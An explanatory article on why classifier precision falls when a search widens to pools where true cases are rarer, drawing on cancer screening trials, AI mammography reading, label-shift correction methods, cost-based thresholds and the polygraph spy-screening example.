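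Taking many tests at once has the same effect as taking one test many times. Shaywitz (2026), in *The Other Side of Bayes*, recalls a calculation about a genetic panel equivalent to 10,000 independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. More than 60% of healthy people would get at least one false alarm.

### When a correct flag does harm

Some cancers grow so slowly, or appear so late in life, that they would never have caused trouble. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. The biopsy correctly shows cancer, so this is not a false alarm, but the patient goes through fear and treatment without benefit.

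The best-known example comes from South Korea, where the government began a national screening programme for several cancers in 1999. The programme did not cover thyroid cancer, but many clinics offered an ultrasound scan of the neck as an extra for $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the 1993 rate, yet the death rate had not changed. More than 40,000 people were diagnosed in 2011, while fewer than 400 died of the disease. Nearly all patients had surgery, and most lost the whole gland and needed hormone pills for life. About 2% of surgical patients were left with paralysed vocal cords. After a group of doctors spoke out against the scans in 2014, the number of operations fell by about a third within a year.

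Precision doesn't reflect this harm, because each overdiagnosed patient counts as a correct flag. A programme that finds more harmless tumours will therefore appear to have better precision. Finding them also raises the measured prevalence, which makes dangerous cases seem more common among the people screened than they are.

Doctors can't tell which individual patients they have overdiagnosed, because they treat nearly everyone they diagnose. Estimates of overdiagnosis therefore come from comparing groups, and they vary widely. The National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer Screening (PDQ®)* gives a range of 20–50% of breast cancers found by screening, and calls both methods behind that range imperfect. If that range is right, 50–80% of the cancers found by screening would have done harm. Since 4.4% of American women who are called back have cancer, about 2–4% of those called back have a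 cancer that would have done harm.

The NHS-Galleri trial leaves the same question open. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 3,637 people in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group. Sasieni and colleagues say they cannot yet tell how many of the extra 237 had cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed later, and how many were overdiagnosed. They think overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because people with cancers detected by such blood tests do not survive unusually long. If they are right, the number of diagnoses in the control group should gradually catch up.

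### Who should be screened?

The usual checklist for starting a screening programme dates from 1968, when James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner wrote it for the World Health Organization. In short form, their ten criteria are:

1. The disease is an important health problem.
2. An accepted treatment exists.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
4. The disease has a recognisable early stage.
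5. A suitable test exists.
6. People find the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the disease develops if untreated.
8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding cases is in proportion to medical spending as a whole.
10. Case-finding continues over time and is not a one-off project.

Of Wilson and Jungner's ten criteria for screening, only the fifth is about the accuracy of the test, and it sets no minimum precision. Most of the others concern what happens after the test flags someone. The Korean ultrasound scans were good at finding thyroid tumours, but they did badly on the seventh and eighth criteria, which require an understanding of how the disease develops and an agreed policy on whom to treat. Nobody could tell which small tumours would grow, and surgeons removed nearly all of them. The tenth criterion, that screening should be a continuing process,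 explains why the later rounds of NHS-Galleri matter more than the first.

Screening programmes also protect their precision by restricting who can join. US guidelines recommend lung scans only for people aged 50 to 80 who smoke heavily or stopped within the past 15 years. GRAIL recommends Galleri for adults at elevated risk, "such as those aged 50 or older". Age is a crude rule, but it works quite well. In the American mammography data from around 1990, women aged 50 and over had 38% of the first screens and 74% of the cancers. Doctors carried out about 15 follow-up procedures for each cancer found in that group, compared with 48 among younger women.

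### AI reading of mammograms

Breast screening programmes already use AI, but mostly to read the images of women they would have screened anyway. This doesn't change the prevalence of cancer among the women screened, so any change in precision has to come from how well the images are read.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly divided about 106,000 women having routine mammograms into two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every image, as is normal in Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored each image for risk. One radiologist read every image, and a second read only those with the highest scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

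| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Precision | 30% | 26% |

The radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. The final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, added cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which indicate how many the readers had missed. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, so AI did no worse and may have done better. Recall was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The trial used one AI system in one country, and some of the extra cancers found with AI may be overdiagnosed.

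*Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* found a similar improvement in routine practice elsewhere, where precision was 14.6% with AI support and 10.6% without it. The comparison was not a randomised trial, so differences between the two groups of women could account for part of the improvement.

These results provide little evidence about what would happen if a health service used the time saved to invite women in their thirties. A more accurate reader would reduce the loss of precision, but cancer is much rarer at that age and dense breast tissue makes the images harder to read.

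### The case for screening more people

Most cancers are outside any screening programme. Recommended screening finds only about 14% of new cancers in the United States and 6% in England, according to GRAIL. Pancreatic and ovarian cancer are each too rare for a dedicated test to have good precision across the whole population, and false alarms would accumulate if each such cancer had a separate test. A multi-cancer test counts any of 50 cancers as a true case, which raises prevalence without changing who is tested. Doctors would find a positive result hard to follow up if they had to search the entire body, but in NHS-Galleri one of the test's top two predictions of the cancer's origin was correct for 92.5% of the cancers it found.

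Finding a cancer can also be worth more in a group where cancer is rarer. Grimm et al. (2022), in *Benefits and Risks of Mammography Screening in Women*, argue for screening women in their forties even though it means more false alarms and biopsies. Cancers at that age are often more aggressive, and a woman whose life is saved has more years ahead of her. They also regard overdiagnosis as a minimal concern in this age group. In the cost model, a higher value per find can make up for lower prevalence, provided that early treatment does save lives.

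Shaywitz, a physician who has long been wary of widespread testing of healthy people, argues that it need not produce so many false alarms. A single result means little when a disease is rare, but each further piece of evidence changes the odds of disease. For example, a blood value that is normal for the population can still be a sharp change for one person.

His main example is an analysis of nearly 30,000 patients in which a group at New York University trained AI models to predict serious prostate cancer. When the models had little information about a patient's past, they wrongly flagged more than 70% of the men without serious prostate cancer. Adding earlier scans and clinical records cut that to below 10%, while recall stayed near 90%. The likelihood ratio therefore rose from about 1.3 to 9 or more. The study used past records from a single centre, so the models still need testing elsewhere.

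More data doesn't always help. PSA is a blood protein used to screen for prostate cancer, and researchers once hoped that the speed at which a man's PSA level rises would reveal more than the level itself, but it added little. Repeating a test also helps little if the same harmless trait causes a false positive each time. Shaywitz accepts that prospective trials must still show that this kind of screening makes patients healthier. The NHS-Galleri trial illustrates the need for such evidence, since half of its positive results were correct but it still missed its main goal.

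### How far does this carry over to security and fraud?

The same arithmetic applies to any classifier. Prevalence falls when a bank extends its checks from suspicious accounts to all accounts, just as it does when a health service extends screening to younger people. The first run through old records is likely to look better than later ones, and repeated scans will eventually flag many innocent customers. The equivalent of overdiagnosis is correctly identifying a minor breach of the rules that would never have hurt anyone.

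However, medicine has a better way to check flagged cases. A biopsy examines the suspicious tissue itself, usually within weeks, and does not depend on the signal that raised the flag. An investigator of suspected fraud or terrorism may have little evidence beyond the records the classifier already used, and may never learn what the suspect intended. Missed cases are even harder to count, because no registry lists every undetected fraud.

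Unlike tumours, fraudsters also change their behaviour in response to screening. Once they learn what triggers a flag, the recall measured in last year's test may no longer apply.

People choose to be screened for cancer. The NHS-Galleri trial invited about 1.5 million people, and 142,826 agreed to take part. Each could weigh the chance of a false alarm against the chance that an early diagnosis would help them. Bank customers and people passing a police camera usually have no such choice, and they gain nothing personally from being flagged, even correctly.

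## Do a classifier's error rates stay the same in a new pool?

People usually forecast precision in a new pool using the recall and false-positive rate from an old one. The 6% forecast for Galleri among people in their early thirties was made this way, as were the age-by-age figures for Apple Watch alerts. Such a forecast is right only if the classifier has the same error rates in the new pool. It may not, since Galleri's false-positive rate varied fourfold with age.

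### When only the mix changes

A classifier's error rates stay the same when the new pool has the same kinds of cases and non-cases, just in different proportions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines this situation, called label shift, as a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same, where y is whether an item is a true case and x is everything the classifier sees about it. A flu epidemic roughly fits this definition. More people have flu, but flu still causes the same fever and cough, so a classifier that uses symptoms catches the same share of flu patients as before. "Prevalence shift" is a broader term for any difference in prevalence, whether or not the cases have changed too.

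Researchers can create a pure label shift by resampling. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find early cancer in images of the gullet. The organisers had 23,176 test images without cancer and 3,232 with it. They kept all the cancer-free images and repeatedly drew one cancer image for every 100 of them, roughly the ratio doctors see in routine check-ups. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would have a precision of 72% on the full collection and 15% at the realistic ratio. Most of the 11 teams' classifiers had low precision at 90% recall.

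Outside such experiments, prevalence is rarely the only thing that changes. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* compares three sets of mammograms. The tumour was malignant in 36 of 78 cases at Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset called iCAD. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. Every model did worse away from its home institution, and the difference in prevalence can't explain all of that. The iCAD set has only two benign masses, far too few to estimate the false-positive rate reliably.

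### The spectrum effect

Many conditions are a matter of degree, and most test errors happen near the dividing line. For example, doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting blood sugar reaches 7.0 mmol/L, and a small measurement error can push someone at 6.9 over the line or someone at 7.1 under it. In a clinic for high-risk patients, many healthy people are just below the line and many diabetics are far above it. In the general population, most healthy people are far below the line, so few of them test positive. The diabetics there tend to have milder disease and are easier to miss.

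A test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower recall and a lower false-positive rate where the disease is rare, according to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. They simulated this by moving the population's average towards or away from a fixed dividing line. Recall and specificity varied by about 30%, and the likelihood ratio changed tenfold. The ratio was highest where the disease was rarest, which partly makes up for the lower prevalence.

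Across 6,909 real accuracy studies of medical tests, both error rates also differed with prevalence. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds that a test flagged a true case were 1.47 times those in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds that it cleared a non-case were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate in the lowest quarter would therefore have about 85% recall and a 10% false-positive rate in the highest.

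Some of the change in measured error rates may come from mistakes in the reference that researchers test the classifier against, such as a biopsy or an expert's opinion. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and the reference catches every true case but wrongly labels 5% of healthy people as sick. Among 1,000 people with a prevalence of 10%, the reference labels 145 people as sick, 45 of whom are healthy. The classifier flags about 95 of the 145, so its recall appears to be 65%. At a prevalence of 50%, the same calculation gives 86%, although the true recall is still 90%.

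*Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Lu, Platt and Dendukuri, 2025) simulated 10,000 studies to see how much this matters. Prevalence and measured recall were uncorrelated when the reference was perfect, but their correlation was about 0.86 when it was imperfect. A real link can also arise when a trait such as age affects both how common a disease is and how easy it is to detect. The 6,909 studies probably include both real links and links created by imperfect references, so their averages are a poor guide to how any particular classifier will change. Human reviewers, who supply the "true" labels for most content and fraud classifiers, are also imperfect references.

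Recall can also differ greatly between pools with similar prevalence. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) compared patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. Pathologists looked for a stomach bacterium under the microscope, and a DNA test served as the reference. The DNA test found the bacterium in 98% of the Portuguese patients and 93% of the Mozambicans. The pathologists spotted it in 100 of the 104 infected Portuguese (96% recall) but only 63 of the 95 infected Mozambicans (66%). Lunet and colleagues think this is probably because the Mozambican patients had fewer bacteria in their stomachs.

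Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017), in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, argue that recall is a property of a test and a population together. They cite an exercise test for heart disease with a recall of 64% in men and 30% in women, though the figure for women comes from a sample of only 37.

The spectrum effect would make the agency's forecast in the earlier example wrong in two ways. The forecast covered 990,000 added people, 495 of them true cases. The right-hand column below uses invented error rates to show what would happen if the true cases in the added group were subtler and the non-cases more clearly innocent.

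| | Forecast | With a spectrum effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.4% |
| Correct flags | 446 | 297 |
| Wrong flags | 9,895 | 3,958 |
| Missed cases | 49 | 198 |
| Precision | 4% | 7% |

The forecast overstates false alarms by a factor of 2.5 and understates missed cases by a factor of four. Investigators would notice that there were fewer false alarms than forecast, but they would probably miss the extra missed cases, since nobody investigates people who weren't flagged.

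### When the new pool is full of lookalikes

The false-positive rate can also rise in a wider pool. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for bacterial throat infections. Its developers try it on 40 patients with such infections and 60 orthopaedic patients with bad knees and healthy throats. Recall and specificity are both 97%. From these rates, a family doctor would expect a precision of 78% at a prevalence of 10%.

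The doctor's patients all have sore throats, many of them from viruses. When researchers try the test in the general population, recall is 72%, the false-positive rate is 8% instead of 3%, and precision is only 50%. The original non-cases were too easy to tell apart from the cases.

Online platforms contain many posts that come close to breaking a rule but don't. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest uses language models to label a daily sample of posts. When experts review the posts that the models wrongly marked as violations, they find that most are borderline and that few are plainly harmless. A test set made up of clear violations and plainly harmless posts would contain few borderline ones, so it would underestimate the false-positive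 rate. The paper doesn't report by how much.

Unfamiliar images can also produce a very high false-positive rate. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) tested a classifier for thyroid lumps, unchanged, on 614 images from a different collection. The classifier wrongly flagged 43% of the benign lumps, and its precision was 54.5%. Its developers had set an uncertainty check to let through about half of all images, but only 21% of the new images passed. This suggests that the new images differed from the earlier ones, though the cause could be different scanners as easily as harder benign cases.

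Whether the false-positive rate rises or falls depends largely on where the original non-cases came from. It tends to fall if they were people who had already aroused suspicion, since most of the wider pool will be easier to classify, and to rise if the developers picked obviously innocent examples. Many pools produce both effects because they contain a large majority who look nothing like a true case and a small group who look very much like one.

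### How a pool changes over time

A pool can change while the classifier and the people running it stay the same. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* lists seasons, new clinical procedures and changes in behaviour among the causes in medicine. In policing and fraud, offenders may also respond to the search. Some move to a place or a payment service that nobody checks, which lowers prevalence in the search pool without reducing crime by the same amount. Others stay and learn to avoid being flagged. Searching can also remove the easily detected cases from the pool, as the first round of NHS-Galleri probably did.

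The table shows how each kind of change could affect a classifier that checks 10,000 items a month. The false-positive rate is 1% in every row.

| | Prevalence | Recall | Flags | Precision | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 90% | 189 | 48% | 10 |
| Off season, or offenders move elsewhere | 0.5% | 90% | 145 | 31% | 5 |
| Easy cases are used up | 0.5% | 60% | 130 | 23% | 20 |
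| Offenders learn to avoid flags | 1% | 30% | 129 | 23% | 70 |

The last two rows have almost the same number of flags and the same precision, but in one the search has removed half the true cases, while in the other all the true cases remain and the classifier misses most of them. An operator who sees fewer flags and more false alarms can't tell from those figures whether the search has succeeded or failed.

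The meaning of a "true case" can also change. Dobi and colleagues point out that platforms revise their rules and companies update their language models. Pinterest therefore records each version of its rules and prompts, and sometimes relabels old posts to keep its figures comparable. In many policy areas, they say, unclear rules and changes in topic cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does.

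### Correcting scores when the new prevalence is known

Many classifiers give each item a probability, and that probability depends on the prevalence in the data used to build them. If the classifier then moves to a pool with a different prevalence, every probability will be wrong. Under label shift, one multiplication corrects them:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

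The prior odds are the prevalence written as odds. The correction works because a prediction combines the prior odds with the evidence about the item, and label shift leaves that evidence unchanged. Dividing the predicted odds by the old prior odds leaves only the evidence, and multiplying by the new prior odds gives the prediction for the new pool.

The first section described an essay labelled "98% AI-generated", a probability equal to odds of 49 to 1. If the detector's makers calibrated it on a collection in which half the essays were AI-written, the old prior odds were 1 to 1. If only 1% of essays in the instructor's course are AI-written, the new prior odds are 1 to 99. The corrected odds are then 49 ÷ 99, or about 0.49, which is a probability of 33%.

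The correction leaves the essays in the same order, so it doesn't make the classifier any better at telling AI-written essays from human-written ones. It also requires that the predictions were accurate in the old pool, where about 98% of essays with that label should have been AI-written. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) examined 30 medical image tasks and found that not correcting for a change in prevalence could badly distort predicted probabilities, decision thresholds and estimates of performance.

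### Estimating an unknown prevalence

Operators seldom know the prevalence in a new pool, but they do know how many items the classifier flags. Flags come from true cases and from non-cases, so

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

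If the agency's classifier flags 3% of a new pool, the estimate is (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or 2.2%. Researchers now use the formula to correct the grades that language models give to other models' answers, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

Black-box shift estimation, the method of Lipton and colleagues, extends the idea to classifiers that sort items into several categories. It needs only a table of how often the classifier mistakes each category for each of the others, and it works even if the classifier is biased or its probabilities are wrong. But the table must be invertible. With two categories, this means recall and the false-positive rate must differ, since otherwise the formula would divide by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the two rates are close. With a recall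 of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%, the formula multiplies any error in the flag rate by five.

Saerens and colleagues published a different method in 2002, which uses the predicted probabilities themselves. It starts from the old prevalence and averages the predictions in the new pool to estimate the new prevalence. It then corrects the predictions for that estimate, averages them again, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

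Suppose a classifier built at 50% prevalence gives every item a probability of either 90% or 10%, and 18% of a new pool gets the higher one. The average prediction is 24%, which is the first estimate of the new pool's prevalence. Correcting the predictions for that prevalence and averaging again gives 16%. Repeating this gives 13%, then 12%, and the estimates settle at 10%. The Rogan-Gladen formula also gives 10% if a prediction of 90% counts as a flag.

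*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that this repeated averaging needs well-calibrated probabilities. It reports that its new method consistently did better on two standard collections of small images. Those collections have ten categories each, so the result may not apply to pools where one item in 10,000 is a true case.

### Why the estimate fails for rare cases

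When prevalence is well below the false-positive rate, nearly all flags are wrong, and the flag rate mostly reflects the false-positive rate. A tiny error in the assumed false-positive rate then makes the estimate badly wrong. At a true prevalence of 0.01%, the agency's classifier should flag 1.009% of people. The table shows what the formula would give if the agency assumed a false-positive rate of exactly 1% but the real rate was slightly different.

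| Real false-positive rate | Flag rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.909% | −0.10% |
| 1.0% | 1.009% | 0.01% |
| 1.1% | 1.109% | 0.12% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate makes the estimated prevalence either negative, which is impossible, or about 12 times the true value. Testing the classifier on 10,000 known non-cases would still leave a standard error of that size. To estimate the prevalence to within about a tenth of its value, the agency would need about 125 million known non-cases, and it would have to be sure that they resembled the non-cases in the new pool.

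Recall affects the measured prevalence much less than the false-positive rate does. According to Dobi and colleagues, at a prevalence of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the violations Pinterest's system measured would be false, and the measured prevalence would be almost twice the true one. If recall fell from 90% to 50%, the measured figure would drop by only 40% of the true prevalence. Pinterest therefore puts most of its checking effort into non-violating posts. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction only when false positives make up a noticeable part of the measured figure, with 10% as a rule of thumb.

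A classifier that flags nothing causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied language models that check AI agents' transactions for faults. In one batch the checker raised no flags, so there was nothing to correct, and the true fault rate could have been almost anything. When a checker catches only about a fifth of the kinds of fault present, a flag rate near zero is no evidence that faults are rare.

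All these methods also depend on error rates staying the same in the new pool. Without the DNA test, a researcher in Mozambique would have found the bacterium in 64% of patients. Correcting for the 96% recall from Portugal would raise that figure only to about 66%, but the DNA test found the bacterium in 93%.

### Telling one kind of change from another

The most dangerous mistake is to treat a rise in false positives as a rise in true cases. Suppose the monthly classifier in the earlier table starts wrongly flagging 2% of non-cases instead of 1%, while prevalence stays at 1%. The flag rate rises from 1.9% to 2.9%. An operator who still assumes the old false-positive rate will use the Rogan-Gladen formula to estimate prevalence at 2.1%, then use the precision formula to estimate precision at 66%. The operator will conclude that precision has risen from 48%, when it has actually fallen to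 31%.

*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) tested models that detect dividing cells on tissue images from a scanner not used in their training. The new scanner changed how often the models flagged cells. Standard methods for estimating prevalence treated this as a change in the number of dividing cells, and their estimates exaggerated that change.

It is also risky to assume that prevalence has stayed the same. For one of those models, moving the threshold to restore the old flag rate raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.725 to 0.760. When the researchers resampled the cells so that 20% were dividing, well below the share in the original data, the same adjustment lowered the score from 0.609 to 0.566.

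Software can sometimes tell these changes apart without any labels. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, first estimate the new prevalence and resample the old images to match it. They then compare the old and new images. If the remaining differences are no larger than expected by chance, prevalence alone has probably changed. Otherwise, the images themselves are different. In batches of 250 mammography exams, monitoring only the classifier's output detected a change of scanners just 25% of the time, while nearly all the methods that compared image features detected it at least 80% of the time.

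A sensitive monitor can also raise false alarms. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal data of two chest X-ray classifiers in ways that left every output essentially unchanged, but a monitor of that data raised an alarm all six times. They conclude that an alarm about changed data does not show that a classifier has got worse.

Another approach is to estimate performance directly from the classifier's confidence in its predictions. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) does this with a tool called MOVAL. The tool is fairly robust when only prevalence changes, but its estimates aren't guaranteed to hold under other changes. The paper advises against relying on MOVAL alone where precision matters most, and recommends having people check or label more items when the estimated prevalence moves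 far from its old value.

Labelling a random sample from the new pool avoids most of these assumptions, but it requires many labels when true cases are rare. At a prevalence of 0.01%, 10,000 random items would contain one true case on average. Pinterest reduces the labelling needed by sampling posts more often if a classifier gives them a high risk score or many people have seen them. It then weights each post to cancel out its extra chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues report that using risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold.

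This method still works when the classifier that produces the scores gets worse. In a simulation with badly degraded scores, the confidence interval was 63% wider, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average. Pinterest also has people check a random part of each day's sample, so it measures the labeller's error rates on current posts instead of relying on rates from an old test.

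## Where should the threshold go when true cases become rarer?

An operator who knows that true cases are rarer in a new pool can raise the threshold. This reduces wrong flags but also misses more true cases, because the scores of the two groups overlap. CREATE (2022), a US research centre that studies terrorism risk, points out that dangerous and harmless people will overlap on any predictive score, however accurate the algorithm. The right threshold therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

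### The cost rule

Suppose an item has a probability p of being a true case. Let C_FN be the net cost of a missed case, meaning how much worse it is to miss a true case than to flag it. Let C_FP be the net cost of a wrong flag, meaning how much worse it is to flag a non-case than to leave it alone. Flagging the item has the lower expected cost when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

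p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case does nine times as much harm as a wrong flag, the operator should flag everything with more than a 10% chance of being a true case. The agency in the earlier example valued a find at $10,000 and put the harm of a wrong flag at $100, so its threshold would be about 1%.

This rule doesn't depend on prevalence, so a 10% cut-off is still right in a pool where true cases are a hundred times rarer, as long as the probabilities reflect the new prevalence. Far fewer items will then reach 10%.

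The costs are easy to get wrong. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) cites a well-known German dataset on bank loans, which assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. The two costs should be equal, because a refusal leaves the bank with the same money either way. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome against the operator's position before the decision.

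Elkan also shows why a single cut-off may not suit every item. In a simple model of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a $1,000 payment, C_FP is $40 and C_FN is $1,020, so the bank should refuse it if the chance of fraud is above 3.8%. For a $10 payment, the cut-off is about 40%.

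The costs also depend on what happens after a flag. If a person can review doubtful items, the single cut-off becomes two. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) calculates both for heart failure predictions. Under its assumed costs, the system clears patients whose predicted risk is below 5%, flags those at 80% or above, and sends the rest to a reviewer, who is assumed never to make a mistake. Doctors have used similar reasoning since at least 1980, when *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* derived one probability for ordering a test and a higher one for treating without it.

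### The rule as a standard of evidence

Operators usually set thresholds on raw scores, and those do have to move with prevalence. Each score has its own likelihood ratio, which is how much more common that exact score is among true cases than among non-cases. (The likelihood ratio of a flag, used so far, is an average over all the scores above the threshold.) In these terms, the cost rule tells the operator to flag an item when

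likelihood ratio of its score > odds against a true case × (C_FP ÷ C_FN)

The evidence needed for a flag rises in proportion to the odds against a true case. If missing a true case is nine times as bad as a wrong flag, then at a prevalence of 1% the evidence must be at least 99 ÷ 9 = 11 times as likely to come from a true case as from a non-case. At 0.01%, this likelihood ratio must be at least 9,999 ÷ 9 = 1,111. Setting the threshold on the likelihood ratio also finds the most true cases possible at any given false-positive rate, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*.

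The formula dates from the 1950s, but many operators have ignored it. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, describe three HIV blood tests whose makers set the thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false positive wasted a pint of blood. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, even though infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000 across the groups tested. If false positives and missed infections are equally harmful, the best threshold is a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 for the group with the lowest rate and about 1 for the group with the highest. The thresholds in use corresponded to ratios between 0.4 and 1.2.

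*Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* (Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats, 2012) compares two tests for latent tuberculosis whose error rates differ mainly because their makers set different thresholds. The first has a recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the second has 88% and 14%. In the United States, where about 5% of people are infected, switching to the second test would produce 38 extra false positives for each extra case found. In Ivory Coast, where about 55% are infected, it would produce only 1.5. Both figures assume that each test has the same error rates in the two countries. Makers usually apply one threshold worldwide, although the FDA raised the second test's threshold for the United States in 2009.

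### A worked example

Suppose a classifier's scores average 0 for non-cases and 3 for true cases, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A threshold of 2.33 catches 75% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of non-cases. The table shows the results for a pool of a million items.

| | 1% prevalence, threshold 2.33 | 0.01% prevalence, threshold 2.33 | 0.01% prevalence, threshold 4.15 |
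|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 7,500 | 75 | 12.5 |
| Wrong flags | 9,900 | 9,999 | 17 |
| Recall | 75% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Precision | 43% | 0.7% | 43% |

Raising the threshold to 4.15 restores the old precision, but the classifier then misses seven in eight true cases. The classifier is good by most standards, since it would score a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case 98% of the time.

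The threshold that restores the old precision is higher than the one that best balances missed cases against wrong flags. At 1% prevalence, an item that scores exactly 2.33 has about an 11% chance of being a true case. Precision at that threshold is higher, at 43%, because it averages over all flagged items, including those with much higher scores. A threshold of 2.33 is therefore right for someone who thinks a missed case is about 8.3 times as bad as a wrong flag. At 0.01% prevalence, someone with the same view should choose 3.86, which lowers precision to 26% and gives a recall of 19%.

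### Four policies for a growing pool

How operators set the threshold matters most when the pool grows. Suppose the same classifier checks 100,000 messages, 1,000 of which are true cases. The operator then adds 9.9 million messages that contain another 1,000 true cases. The table compares four policies, each with one threshold for the whole pool. The cost rule uses the 8.3 ratio from above.

| | Threshold | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
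|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before widening | 2.33 | 750 | 990 | 43% |
| Fixed threshold | 2.33 | 1,500 | 99,980 | 1.5% |
| Fixed number of alerts | 3.67 | 506 | 1,234 | 29% |
| Precision target of 43% | 3.90 | 370 | 489 | 43% |
| Cost rule | 3.63 | 526 | 1,398 | 27% |

With a fixed threshold, the number of wrong flags grows almost in proportion to the size of the pool. This operator would accept at most about 12,450 wrong flags to find the 1,500 true cases, but the classifier produces eight times that many, so switching it off would be better than keeping that threshold.

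A fixed number of alerts suits a team that can review only so many a day. But here it finds a third fewer true cases than before, even though the pool now contains twice as many, because high-scoring non-cases from the added group have pushed true cases from the original group off the list. A fixed number also misses more cases during a surge and gives reviewers weak alerts when there are few cases to find.

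An operator who sets the threshold to meet the precision target finds even fewer true cases. The target limits the share of flags that are wrong but gives the operator no reason to find more true cases, so a handful of near-certain flags would satisfy it.

Even the cost rule finds fewer cases than before the widening. The fault lies in using one threshold for two very different groups. The operator knows which group each message came from, and a score of 3 is much stronger evidence in the original group, where 1% are true cases, than in the added one, where 0.01% are. Giving each group its own threshold improves all three of the policies that adjust to the pool:

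| | Threshold, original group | Threshold, added group | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of alerts | 2.50 | 4.03 | 844 | 896 | 49% |
| Precision target of 43% in each group | 2.33 | 4.15 | 875 | 1,155 | 43% |
| Cost rule | 2.33 | 3.86 | 945 | 1,549 | 38% |

Every policy now finds more cases than it did before the search widened, and the team with a fixed number of alerts does so with no extra work. These figures assume that scores follow the same two curves in both groups. A spectrum effect would change the figures.

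### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Sometimes no threshold is acceptable. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether the US government should use lie detectors to look for spies among its staff. A polygraph records bodily reactions, such as heart rate, while a person answers questions. The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test that scores a randomly chosen spy higher than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. It compared two thresholds for this test.

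| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Spies missed | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 5% |

The strict threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but it misses most of the spies, and 95% of the employees it flags are still not spies. The council called this an unacceptable choice and concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

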